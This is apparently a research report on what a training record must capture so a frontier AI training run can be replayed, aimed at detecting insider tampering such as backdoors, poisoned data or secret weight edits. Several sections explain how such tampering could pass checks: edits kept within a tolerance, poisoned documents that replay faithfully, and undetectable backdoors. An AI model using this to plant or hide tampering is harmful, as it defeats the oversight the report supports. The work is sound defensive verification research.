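# What a training record must capture to make a frontier AI training run replayable

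## Why replay a training run, and what replay means

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model from data. Replaying a run means rerunning all or part of it from the record its operators kept and comparing the result with the original. Engineers do this to track down faults. A replay can also supply evidence of how a model was made that is hard to get from the finished model alone. This second use comes from research on international agreements about AI.

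Several states might jointly run a laboratory that trains a frontier model, meaning a model near the limit of what AI can currently do. A year later, one partner might suspect that an insider altered the model during training, for example by slipping extra documents into the data or editing the model's weights directly, even though it passes all its tests. In this report, the training record is the material the laboratory would need to have kept for the partners to settle the question. A run is replayable if somebody who holds its record can rerun any part of it and arrive at the same model.

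Insiders have allegedly interfered with AI training before. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who, according to the company, "maliciously interfered" with its training tasks (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to the company's account in TechNode (2024), the intern tampered with the tasks in June and July because of a grievance over the allocation of resources, and official projects were not harmed. The intern allegedly did this by manipulating code (Insurance Journal, 2024). These allegations are only ByteDance's side of the story. Colleagues tend to notice this kind of sabotage because their work stops working, but they may not notice a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen signal, because the insider who plants it wants everything to keep working.

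### The parts of a training run

A model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps. In each step, the system runs the model on a batch (a small portion of the data) and measures the error. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight moved slightly. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. Most optimizers also carry running averages of earlier gradients from one step to the next, so two runs with identical weights but different averages can end up with different weights after the next step.

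The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state at one step. Engineers keep checkpoints mainly to restart after a crash, but checkpoints also divide the run into segments that someone can replay separately. To replay a segment, they load its starting checkpoint, feed in the same batches in the same order, and compare the result with the next saved checkpoint.

Training also needs random numbers, for the initial weights and usually for shuffling the data. A computer generates them by formula from a starting value, the random seed, and the same seed and formula give the same sequence. But the seed alone is not enough to replay a run. According to *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used software library for training, results may differ between PyTorch releases and between platforms even with identical seeds.

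The last tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that reduces a file of any size to a short string. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. On the day it saves a checkpoint, the laboratory can give its partners the checkpoint's hash, which is then called a commitment. No one can later swap in a different checkpoint without the partners noticing, and the checkpoint itself can stay secret.

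### Where the demand for records comes from

The proposal that developers keep such records for outside checkers goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to confirm that a company or a rival state had not trained a forbidden model. Under the scheme, chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights in their memory. The developer would then have to account for each fingerprint with a "training transcript" containing the run's settings and random seed, the training data in order, and a series of intermediate checkpoints. The weights follow almost entirely from the settings and the data, so repeating the training described in a true transcript should lead to the logged weights. Shavit thought it plausible, though unproven, that a false transcript leading to the same weights would be very hard to construct.

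Rerunning the whole training would cost as much as the original run, and the developer would have to hand over its data and weights. Even two runs by an honest developer would diverge because of hardware noise, and a dishonest developer might forge a second transcript that ends at the same weights. To reduce the cost, Shavit draws on an earlier scheme called Proof-of-Learning, in which the checker picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, reruns only the training between them, and accepts a result close to the later checkpoint. To protect secrets, the developer first reports only hashes of its files, and later opens the files inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Forgery remained an open problem, and other researchers had already published attacks on Proof-of-Learning.

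Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assess the scheme with an agreement between the United States and China in mind. They rate the first half, a registry of training transcripts, as highly feasible, with less than a year of development. They rate the second half, re-running parts of a run in a data centre that all parties trust, as moderately feasible, with one to five years of development. The main drawback they see is the need for access to code and weights, which by then might be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. A data centre secure enough for both sides could require new hardware.

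These are rough estimates from November 2024, but the gap between them matters for a shared laboratory. The partners can wait until a suspicion arises to build the facility for checking, but they have to log the order of the data during training because they can't record it afterward.

The shared laboratory also differs from the setting of both proposals, where the suspect is the developer as a whole and controls nearly all the evidence. In a shared laboratory, the suspect is a person or one delegation, and the other partners can collect hashes during the run. The partners own the model together, so they have less to hide from one another. But an insider with administrator rights may be able to alter the record along with the model.

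### Why the order of addition changes the result

How strict a replay can be depends on how much honest runs drift apart, and most of that drift comes from rounding. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so engineers split the work across thousands. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways of doing this. Chips may share a single matrix multiplication, process different parts of the batch, or process different stretches of a long text. Each chip computes a partial sum, and the system adds these sums. Because a computer rounds after every addition, the total can depend on how the sums are grouped, which it would not in exact arithmetic.

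Take 32-bit floating-point numbers, a common format for these sums. The format keeps 24 significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to about 16.8 million, but around 100 million only multiples of eight exist. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and so:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

The three numbers are the same in both lines. In mathematical terms, rounded addition is not associative. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives a version with 10³⁰ in place of 100 million, and notes that some of these differences disappear when the system converts the sum to a coarser format, while others survive and affect later calculations. Longer sums have more possible outcomes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines,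 takes eight numbers whose true total is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different answers.

The chips themselves are mostly predictable. In another test in the same essay, a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI training) multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times and produced exactly the same bits every time. But in some operations, whichever part of the chip finishes first adds its share first, so the order of addition varies from run to run. One such operation is the standard fast method for computing gradients through attention, a central component of language models. PyTorch offers a fixed-order alternative, but according to its documentation, such alternatives are often slower.

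With those operations under control, the software and the machine layout determine the reduction order (the order in which the machine adds numbers). The layout is the number of chips and how the work is divided among them. Rhyner and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Repeating a run on two GPUs reproduced it bit for bit. Moving to four GPUs, with everything else identical, changed some of the model's next-word predictions before training began, and the training error then took a slightly different course. In a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many predictions changed as in the usual 16-bit format. The training record should therefore include the layout, which matters more as laboratories move to lower-precision formats.

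*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a deterministic computation, which gives the same bits every time on the same machine with the same environment, from one that gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. The second property is stronger. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues achieved it for a model of 1.6 billion weights, so that anybody can check a training step on a home computer, but their training ran at roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary optimised code. For plain determinism on a fixed layout, Rhyner and colleagues list a reported slowdown of 2% in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library. A laboratory that records its layout and keeps matching machines for the replay can avoid most of the larger slowdown.

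### Three standards for a match

In a bit-exact replay, every bit of the resulting weights must match the original. The partners can check this easily by comparing two hashes, without anyone handing over the weights. A match shows that this code, with these data and settings, turned this checkpoint into the next one. If an insider edited one weight between the two checkpoints, or fed in a document that the record omits, the hashes will almost certainly differ.

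A match does not show that the recorded inputs were harmless. If the insider put poisoned documents into the official dataset, the record contains them and the replay reproduces the backdoored model perfectly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder trick that would also replay perfectly, in which the "training" code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. So tampering either breaks the replay or is somewhere in the record, where a person still has to find it. Replay still helps, because people can read documents and code but cannot yet read billions of weights in that way.

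A different library version or a faulty chip can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch points to tampering only if the record is complete enough to rule out innocent causes.

**The same weights within a tolerance.** A tolerance-based replay allows for noise. In the rule that Shavit takes from Proof-of-Learning, the checker starts from the checkpoint at step *i*, reruns *k* steps, and accepts if

‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

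W is the original set of weights and W′ is the replayed set. The bars mean Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. The limit ε has to exceed the noise that hardware produces in an honest replay of *k* steps.

Checking that the replayed weights are within a set distance of the recorded ones can expose a large departure from the record, such as a different dataset, but it can miss small edits. In a hypothetical model with a billion weights, noise that shifts each weight by one millionth produces a total distance of about 0.03. An insider who changes a thousand weights by one thousandth each adds an edit of the same length, and the noise and the edit together still fall within a limit of 0.05. A second test for the largest single change would catch this edit, but not one spread thinly over all the weights. This example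 doesn't show whether an edit that small could plant a useful backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues argue that checks of this kind can miss backdoors, since a few data points are enough to create one.

The case for allowing a tolerance is practical. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, argues that bit-exact replay is difficult to deploy in optimised training systems, and bases its tolerance on the variation seen in honest runs. Baker and colleagues consider both removing each source of variation and modelling it statistically. They note that in some training experiments the hardware's random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. This is more reassuring about crude cheating than about an insider who knows the tolerance and stays within it.

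The length of the replayed segment also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, slightly changed one, and trained both with identical data order and no other noise. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies reach clearly different solutions. Later in training, changes that small no longer did so. These networks were far smaller than frontier models, but rounding differences also introduce small changes. A long replay of the early part of a run, on a different machine layout, could therefore end far from the original even if nobody had cheated, while a short segment gives the two runs less time to diverge.

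The loosest standard for a replay requires only that a second run produce a model with similar abilities. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, does not require matching weights, because two runs of the same procedure from different random starts reach different but equally valid weights, leaving no single correct result to compare against. It checks instead whether the result looks like the product of a genuine run. That reasoning holds for a checker who lacks the original random draws. But if the record contains those draws and everything else the run depended on, there is one correct result.

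Similar behaviour can support a claim that a training recipe works, but it is very little evidence against tampering, because a backdoor is designed not to show up in tests. Even full access to the weights may not reveal one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for one class of networks, with a fixed random first layer, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no examination of the finished model can reliably detect. The dishonest procedure differs from the honest one only in how the trainer draws the random numbers for that layer, so a replay that starts from the saved initial weights would reproduce the backdoor without revealing it. The partners would have to check how the laboratory drew those numbers. They can do so if the laboratory generates the initial weights from a short seed with a publicly known generator and keeps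 the seed, as Shavit suggests for other reasons.

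## What one training step depends on: the minimum record in theory

The most direct way for the partners to check that nothing is missing from a training record is to write a single training step as a function and list its arguments:

S(t+1) = F( S(t), B(t), H(t), C, E )

S(t) is the training state just before step t, meaning all the values the run carries from one step to the next. B(t) is the batch, meaning the exact pieces of text in their exact order. H(t) is the set of hyperparameters in force at that step, which are settings that people choose and the model does not learn. One example is the learning rate, which scales how far the weights move. C is the code. E is the execution environment, meaning the library versions, the type of chip and the machine layout. If F is deterministic, the same five arguments always give the same next state, bit for bit.

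Random draws have no argument of their own, because the current state of the random-number generator belongs in S(t).

Engineers also intervene during a run. If they lower the learning rate or swap a dataset, they change H or B, and the formula still holds. If they return to an earlier checkpoint or edit the weights by hand, they replace S(t) with something that F did not produce, so the record needs a separate entry for the change. A secret edit makes the same kind of change without recording it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a scheme for certifying how a model was trained, defines cheating this way and counts the steps at which the recorded weights and optimizer state differ from what the declared function would have produced.

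Researchers draw the line between state and inputs in different places. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients, fixes the settings in advance and treats only the batch as a separate input to each step. Its state must therefore include the weights, optimizer averages, random-generator state, position in the learning-rate schedule, step counters and data position. Xia, Xu and Wang warn that a snapshot of the model alone is insufficient. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), which aims to replay runs with some documents removed, keeps only the weights and optimizer state in S. It puts the rest in a written plan that gives a seed, a learning rate and a step number for every small portion of a batch.

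Either division works, as long as every item is on one side or the other. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses a training transcript much like the one in Shavit's earlier proposal, with checkpoints that contain only the weights. Taken literally, that transcript omits the optimizer state, so nobody could use it to exactly replay a segment from the middle of a typical run.

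### What a rerun can regenerate and what it cannot

Some of these items come from outside the run, and the laboratory cannot recompute them if it loses them: the initial weights (or the seed and code that generate them), the data and its order, the other random seeds, the hyperparameters, the code, the environment and the human changes. Everything else can be computed from these. Applying F to the initial state gives the state after one step, and repeating this gives each later state, up to the finished model.

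Abdullah X gives a short proof of this by induction. If two runs are in the same state before a step, receive the same inputs and compute deterministically, they are in the same state after it. They start in the same state, so they finish in the same state, and a fully deterministic run therefore needs no intermediate checkpoint. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), a paper from Germany's federal office for information security, also concludes that, given the training method, the initial weights and the list of data items used at each step completely determine the final network.

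Apart from the data, the part of the record that nobody can regenerate is small. Abdullah X continued training a model with 2.8 billion weights for 1,266 steps and logged the plan during the run. The log was 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of the size of one checkpoint. A replay from the initial checkpoint matched every number in the model and the optimizer state. However, this run used a single GPU, where keeping the reduction order fixed is much easier than on thousands.

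The proof fails if F is not deterministic. A rerun from the beginning then reaches a slightly different state at step 1,000, and the saved checkpoint is the only evidence of the original run's state at that step. So a laboratory that gives up determinism has to treat its checkpoints as irreplaceable.

Even if training is perfectly deterministic, it is worth keeping some checkpoints to avoid a full rerun. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) reports training the larger of its DeepSeek-V4 models, with 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Its batches grew to 94.4 million tokens, which implies about 350,000 steps or more. If the partners in a shared laboratory doubted step 300,000 of such a run, they could start from the last checkpoint saved before that step instead of repeating about six-sevenths of the run to reach it.

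A replay that starts midway, however, at step 300,000 for example, needs a checkpoint containing every item in S(300,000). That includes the optimizer state, which a replay from step 0 would rebuild. If anything is missing from the checkpoint, the replay goes wrong from there.

### Weights and the optimizer's averages

The weights usually exist in two versions. To save time and memory, most large runs compute with 16-bit or smaller numbers, but the optimizer applies its updates to a 32-bit master copy. The 16-bit format BF16 has no values between 1 and about 1.0078, so a weight of 1.001 in the master copy becomes 1 in the working copy. With a peak learning rate of 0.0002, as in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, the missing 0.001 could be several steps' movement. A checkpoint with only the working copy loses the difference between the two copies for every weight. A checkpoint can omit the working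 copy, because the code can recreate it by rounding the master copy again.

The optimizer state comes next. The most common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight: *m*, an average of recent gradients *g*, and *v*, an average of their squares. At each step it updates them as follows:

- m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g
- v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

The decay rates β₁ and β₂ are often 0.9 and 0.999. Both averages start from zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam divides them by correction terms that depend on the step number t. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) gives these as 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ. The weight then moves by the learning rate times the corrected *m*, divided by the square root of the corrected *v*. (Adam also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which the example below ignores.)

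Suppose a single weight starts at 1.0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the gradients are 1 and then 0.1. In the first step, *m* becomes 0.1 and *v* becomes 0.001. Bias correction raises both to 1, so the weight moves by the full learning rate, to 0.9.

In the second step, both averages still contain the larger first gradient. *m* is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and *v* is 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001009. Dividing them by their correction terms, 0.19 and 0.001999, gives 0.526 and 0.505. The weight moves by 0.1 × 0.526 / √0.505, or about 0.074, and ends near 0.826.

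Suppose the run stops after the first step and restarts from a file that contains only the weight, 0.9. Both averages are zero again and the step number is back at 1. The gradient of 0.1 gives *m* = 0.01 and *v* = 0.00001, which the correction turns into 0.1 and 0.01. Since 0.1 / √0.01 = 1, the weight moves by the full learning rate and ends at 0.800. The first step after a reset always has this size, however small the gradient is.

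Losing the step counter alone does nearly as much damage. If both averages are kept but the count restarts at 1, the weight ends at about 0.8004. Keeping the counter but losing the averages is worst late in a run, when the correction terms are close to 1 and no longer compensate for averages that start from zero. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) works this case out for weights that a training method removes and later restores. With the usual decay rates, a restored weight's first step is about 3.16 times the learning rate.

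In practice, training often recovers from such a reset. Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, repeatedly interrupted the fine-tuning of a small language model. When the full state survived each interruption, the result exactly matched that of an uninterrupted run. When Mitra cleared the averages each time and gradually raised the learning rate again, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 24.86 to 25.61 under frequent short pauses. *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for making checkpoints smaller, reports that leaving out the averages can also cause large spikes in the training error when training resumes.

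A team that only wants a good model might accept a loss like the one Mitra measured, but it would make a replay fail because almost every weight would differ from the original. Smooth restarts after crashes are therefore weak evidence that a laboratory's checkpoints are complete.

An exact replay needs both averages, even if one matters more for stability, because every step uses *m* for the direction of movement and *v* as a divisor that sets the scale. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports a related test on a model of 60 million weights, in which randomly skipping updates to *m* destabilised training far more than skipping updates to *v*.

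The optimizer state that must be recorded depends on the optimizer. DeepSeek trained most parts of its V4 models with Muon, which keeps one running sum of gradients, called momentum, in place of Adam's two averages. At each step, Muon multiplies the old momentum by 0.95, adds the new gradient, and puts the resulting matrix through ten rounds of multiplication that even out its strength in different directions. DeepSeek used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, for the input and output layers and a few smaller parts. The record for such a run has to include which optimizer handled which weights and the coefficients for the ten rounds (DeepSeek used one set for the first eight and another for the last two).

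### Schedules

Hyperparameters rarely stay constant in large runs, so a single entry in the record is usually not enough. For the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, the learning rate rose to 0.00027 over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for most of the run, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. The batch size grew to 75.5 million tokens, and the length of the training texts increased from about 4,000 tokens to a million in four stages. The model used ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens and a sparser kind later. The weight of one term in the training error dropped from 0.3 to 0.1 when the learning rate began to fall.

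In principle, the formula for each schedule and the step counter are enough to recover all of these values. Logging the actual values is safer, because a cosine may round differently in another version of a library and engineers sometimes depart from the planned schedule. Abdullah X logged the learning rate as a 4-byte number for every small portion of a batch and wrote it into the optimizer during the replay. Even if all the hyperparameters together took 100 bytes per step, a run of 350,000 steps would produce only 35 megabytes.

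The counter must also track training progress rather than elapsed time. Mitra describes a faulty setup in which the schedule followed wall-clock time, so the learning rate kept falling while the machines stood idle. A replay with that setup would not reproduce the original learning rates, because it takes a different amount of time and pauses at different moments.

Some schedules are not fixed in advance. In *SOLAR* (2026), a small learned policy chooses learning rates during the run, so the policy is part of the training state. After a failure, the system restores the weights, optimizer, schedule, mixed-precision state, random generators and data position, but deliberately keeps what the policy just learned from the failure. This is sensible for training, but it means that a replay needs a record of both the policy and the rollback. In a test, the restored run used identical data and matched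 the reference run to within 3 × 10⁻⁷, which would pass many tolerance-based checks but fail a bit-exact one.

### Small values that are easy to forget

*DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) measured the contents of a checkpoint for a model with 7 billion weights. The weights took 13 gigabytes and the optimizer state 82. Everything else, including random seeds and configuration, took about 40 megabytes, or 0.04% of the total. Most of the values a home-made checkpoint is likely to lack are no larger than this.

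A training step that uses the 16-bit format FP16 can also depend on the loss scale. Very small gradients round to zero in FP16, so the software multiplies the training error by a large factor, the loss scale, before computing the gradients and divides them by it afterwards. If a gradient overflows, the software skips that update and lowers the factor. After many steps without an overflow, it raises the factor again. A replay that starts with the wrong factor may skip different updates from the original run. *CropCop* (2026), which trained a plant-disease classifier in short sessions on a public platform, logged ten skipped updates and did not advance the optimizer's state for any of them.

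A skipped update differs from an update with a gradient of zero. In the example above, skipping the second update would leave the weight at 0.9, but a second gradient of zero would still move it to about 0.833, because *m* still contains the first gradient. Abdullah X makes the same distinction for batches that have lost all their documents.

Training in 8-bit formats can add another hidden item to the record. These formats cover a narrow range of values, so the software must rescale each block of numbers to fit. Some methods compute the scale from the current numbers alone, while others use the largest values seen over many recent steps. In the second case, the checkpoint must include that history, or the replay will round numbers differently in its first steps.

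Mixture-of-experts models have biases that the optimizer does not update. A router in these models sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the system spreads the load by adding a bias to each expert's score before the router chooses. It lowers the bias by a fixed amount when an expert has received too many tokens and raises it when the expert has received too few. The original proposal, *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), found that an adjustment of 0.001 worked well, and DeepSeek-V4 uses the same value. An expert that is overloaded for 100 consecutive steps therefore has its score lowered by 0.1. If a restart resets the biases to zero, the router sends tokens to different experts from the first batch onward. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion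 weights but only about 22,000 of these biases in its main layers, which would fit in 100 kilobytes.

DeepSeek-V4 also has a mode in which the router's choices are computed with weights from some steps earlier. The current weights are then not enough to determine the next step, so S(t) must also include either the older weights or the choices already computed with them. The system turns this mode on automatically when the training error spikes, after a short rollback, and later turns it off. The checkpoint must therefore also record whether the mode is on and when it will end.

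Many runs also keep an averaged copy of the weights, which often performs better than the latest weights. If this copy doesn't feed back into training, the main weights will replay correctly without it. But if the laboratory releases the averaged copy, the partners could verify every training step and still have no weights that match the model in use.

The random generators and the data position complete the state. A large run may have separate generators on every chip. DeepSeek rounds some gradients up or down at random before sending them between chips, so even rounding can depend on a generator's state. The data position is small enough to save at every step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a system that does this, while saving weights and optimizer state to permanent storage every 100 steps.

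This list omits gradients because *CropCop* saves only between weight updates. Systems usually process a batch in portions and add up the gradients before updating the weights, so a save partway through would have to include the partial total. The record still has to show where each portion began and ended, because a different grouping changes the order of addition.

### The list as a table

The sizes below are for 32-bit master weights and averages, and for the run of 33 trillion tokens and 350,000 steps described above. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for training with Adam, of 12 bytes per weight for the master copy and the two averages, plus 2 for the 16-bit working copy. The last column compares each item with the list Berghoff proposed in 2020.

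| Item | Why a replay needs it | Rough size | When to log it | In Berghoff's list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, or their seed and generating code | Starting point of the whole run | A few bytes for a seed, 4 bytes per weight otherwise | Once | Yes |
| Training data | Determines the gradients | About 4 bytes per token, or 130 terabytes | Once, and at every change | As hashes |
| Data order and batch boundaries | Same text in another order gives other weights | From a short rule to a few bytes per document | Every step, or the rule once | Order only |
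| Random seeds and generator states | Fix every random draw | Bytes to kilobytes per process | Seeds once, states at each checkpoint | Yes |
| Hyperparameters in force | Scale and shape each update | About 35 megabytes for the run | Every step | Values, but no schedule |
| Code and configuration | Define F | Megabytes | At the start and at every change | Only the architecture and method |
| Execution environment and machine layout | Fix the rounding | Kilobytes to describe, gigabytes for a full software image | At the start and at every restart | No |
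| Human changes and rollbacks | Explain states that F did not produce | Usually kilobytes each | At every event | No |
| Full-precision weights | Start of a segment | 4 bytes per weight | Each checkpoint | Yes |
| Optimizer averages | Set direction and size of the next update | 8 bytes per weight for Adam, 4 for Muon | Each checkpoint | "If applicable" |
| Step counter and data position | Set Adam's correction, the schedules and the next batch | Bytes to kilobytes | Every step | Yes |
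| Loss scale and low-precision scaling history | Decide rounding and skipped updates | Bytes to megabytes | Each checkpoint, and at every skipped update | No |
| Expert-routing biases | Decide which experts a token reaches | Under 100 kilobytes | Each checkpoint | No |
| Older weights or stored routing choices | Needed while routing runs on old weights | Depends on the delay | Each checkpoint in that mode | No |
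| Averaged weights | Needed to match the model if this is the released version | Up to 4 bytes per weight | Each checkpoint | No |

Berghoff wrote for networks of up to about 2²⁷ (134 million) weights. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has roughly 12,000 times as many. The paper describes a training step as a function from weights and a batch to new weights. It adds the optimizer's values only in an appendix, with storage for one extra number per weight, but Adam needs two. Berghoff expected others to extend the list, though, and called for a standard version.

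The paper also states that the listed information makes the result of training deterministic. That may be true on one machine whose software never changes, but it stops being true in a run on thousands of chips once engineers replace a failed machine and divide the work differently. An honest run would then fail its own replay if the record had no entry for the layout. The partners also could not tell an approved rollback from a secret edit without an entry for human changes, because the recorded training steps cannot reproduce the state that either one leaves.

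## Recording data order, random draws and generated data

The tokens that enter each training step depend on the dataset, the random seed, the data loader (the software that reads the data and sends it to the chips) and the machines the loader runs on. A record of only the dataset's name and the seed is therefore not enough to reconstruct the batches.

Besides shuffling, a loader reads files called shards, which each hold part of the dataset, and turns their documents into tokens. It mixes sources such as web pages and code in set proportions, packs the documents into sequences of a fixed length, and groups the sequences into batches. To keep up with the chips, many workers do this in parallel and prefetch batches, meaning they prepare them in advance.

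### Why a seed does not fix the order

Parallel workers can change the order of the data by finishing at different times. *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (Mittal, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Uber, where training runs with identical settings and fixed seeds received batches in different orders. The shuffling worked correctly, but all workers took files from one shared queue and put finished data into another, so the order depended on which worker was fastest. Adding workers made the problem worse. The engineers gave each worker its own queues and collected the results in a fixed rotation. The difference in accuracy between identical runs fell from about 0.5% to 0.13%, partly because of other changes. These were recommendation models, but loaders for language models also use parallel workers.

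Without such races, the order can still depend on the loader's settings. TensorFlow's *TFDS and determinism* warns that the order of examples stays the same only if the two settings that control how the loader alternates between files are unchanged. NVIDIA's *Reproducible Scaling* explains how to keep the same batches with its Energon loader when the number of machines changes. Among other conditions, the number of processes times the number of workers per process must stay the same. A run that moves from 512 processes with four workers each to 1,024 processes must therefore use two workers per process.

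Some loaders pack short documents into fixed-length sequences, so the contents of each sequence can depend on what was packed earlier. *Zephon* (Böther, Wills et al., 2026) gives an example with two boxes (sequences) of capacity 10 and items (documents) of size 3. One packer starts with both boxes empty and another starts with one box half full. Even if both receive identical items, their packing never converges. If a crash erases a loader's partly filled sequences, the loader may therefore pack every later sequence differently.

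Böther and colleagues also measured how much data order matters. They trained a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens, using 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs, always from the same initial weights. With a standard loader, the best and worst results differed by 0.92 points on one set of tests and 0.56 on another. With their own loader, Zephon, which delivers the same batches at every GPU count, the gaps shrank to 0.06 and 0.007. Most of the difference between runs therefore came from data order rather than rounding.

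Large runs can change machines partway through. The open project Marin started training its 32-billion-parameter model on four groups of Google's TPU chips and continued on three when spare capacity ran out. Its batch of 8,192 sequences did not divide evenly by three, so the team cut the batch to 7,680 at step 18,500 and restored it at step 21,010. A replay that kept the larger batch would be about 1.3 million sequences further through the training data than the original run by step 21,010.

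A dataset's contents can also change while its name stays the same. Marin accidentally trained on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because one of its data bundles contained a file of them. The team had updated its preprocessing code to drop the file, but the run used an older processed copy that was still on the cluster. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from its name and the corrected code would get different tokens from those used in training.

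The record therefore needs a manifest, a list of all the processed files with the exact version, length and cryptographic hash of each. The hashes are needed because an insider could replace a document with another of the same length. The manifest must also record how the loader reads the files. MaxText, a training library from Google, computes a fingerprint from the sequence length, number format, tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) and list of files. If any of these changes, a resumed run receives different batches without warning.

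The data loader in OLMo-core, the library behind the open Olmo models, has a similar safeguard (*Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader*). It will not resume if the dataset's fingerprint differs from the one in the checkpoint. However, an engineer can make the loader issue a warning instead, so a shared laboratory should log each time this is done.

### Logging the order or computing it

The laboratory can record the data order by logging the identifiers of the samples in every batch, or by defining the order with a function that anyone can recompute.

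OLMo-core shuffles the dataset with a random generator seeded with the run's seed plus the number of the current pass through the data. It then saves the resulting order as a file with one 4-byte number per window, the stretch of tokens that the model reads as one example. NVIDIA's Megatron library also saves its shuffled order in lists and, according to NVIDIA's *datasets package*, ties each list to a hash.

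Marin's loader computes the order as it goes and stores no list. For most of the 32B run it used this formula:

p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

Here x is a position in the shuffled order, N is the number of items to shuffle, and a and b are constants, where a shares no factor with N other than 1. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the loader reads each item exactly once, in the order 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7.

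The formula takes little compute, but it shuffles poorly if *a* is very small or very large, because neighbouring items stay close together. Near step 190,000, the training error shifted and did not return to its earlier level, while the error on held-out data stayed steady. Marin concluded that the batches contained related data. The team went back to step 160,000 and switched to a Feistel permutation, which splits the binary digits of the position into halves and mixes them in several rounds. A record of this run must specify which formula applied to which steps. Both formulas can be reversed, so partners who find a suspicious document could work out when it was used in training.

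The table estimates what each method would take for a run of 15 trillion tokens. It assumes windows of 4,096 tokens, batches of 50 million tokens (300,000 steps), and 1,356 tokens per document, the average in OPEN-1B's data. It also assumes one-gigabyte processed files, each taking 200 bytes in the manifest.

| What the laboratory keeps | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens themselves | 15 trillion × 4 bytes | 60 terabytes |
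| Log with a number for each window | 3.7 billion × 4 bytes | 15 gigabytes |
| Log with a number for each document | 11.1 billion × 8 bytes | 88 gigabytes |
| Log with a hash of each document | 11.1 billion × 32 bytes | 354 gigabytes |
| Function, seed and manifest | 60,000 files × 200 bytes | 12 megabytes |
| Hash of each batch | 300,000 × 32 bytes | 10 megabytes |

The log of windows is enough only if the laboratory cuts the windows before training and keeps them. If the loader packs documents during training, the log has to record which documents the loader packed and where it cut them. Even the largest log in the table is less than 1% of the size of the data, so storage hardly affects the choice of log.

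Logging the data order and computing it with a seeded function protect against different problems. A log still works if a later version of a library shuffles differently from the same seed. A function fixes the order before the run starts, so an extra document can be detected because it doesn't match that order. A log alone would just list the extra document with the others.

A shared laboratory would probably do best to record the function plus a hash of the tokens in each batch. Böther and colleagues used such hashes to confirm that their batches stayed the same whatever number of GPUs they used. The partners could recompute all the hashes on ordinary processors, without training anything, and a mismatch would show the exact step where the data differed. This checks what the loader delivered, but checking that the chips trained on it requires a replay.

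### How OPEN-1B defines its data stream

OPEN-1B, the model that the company Gensyn built so that outsiders could replay any step, is a fully worked example of an order defined by a function. Donaghy and colleagues first define one long sequence of windows without any reference to machines, and only then divide it among the chips. The process has five stages:

1. **Source.** A random generator, which starts from the training seed alone, picks the source of the next document. There are four sources: general web pages, educational web pages, code, and scientific and mathematical text. The chance of each is its share of the tokens divided by its average document length. Scientific and mathematical text makes up 8% of the tokens, but its documents are long, so it supplies only about 1.6% of the documents.
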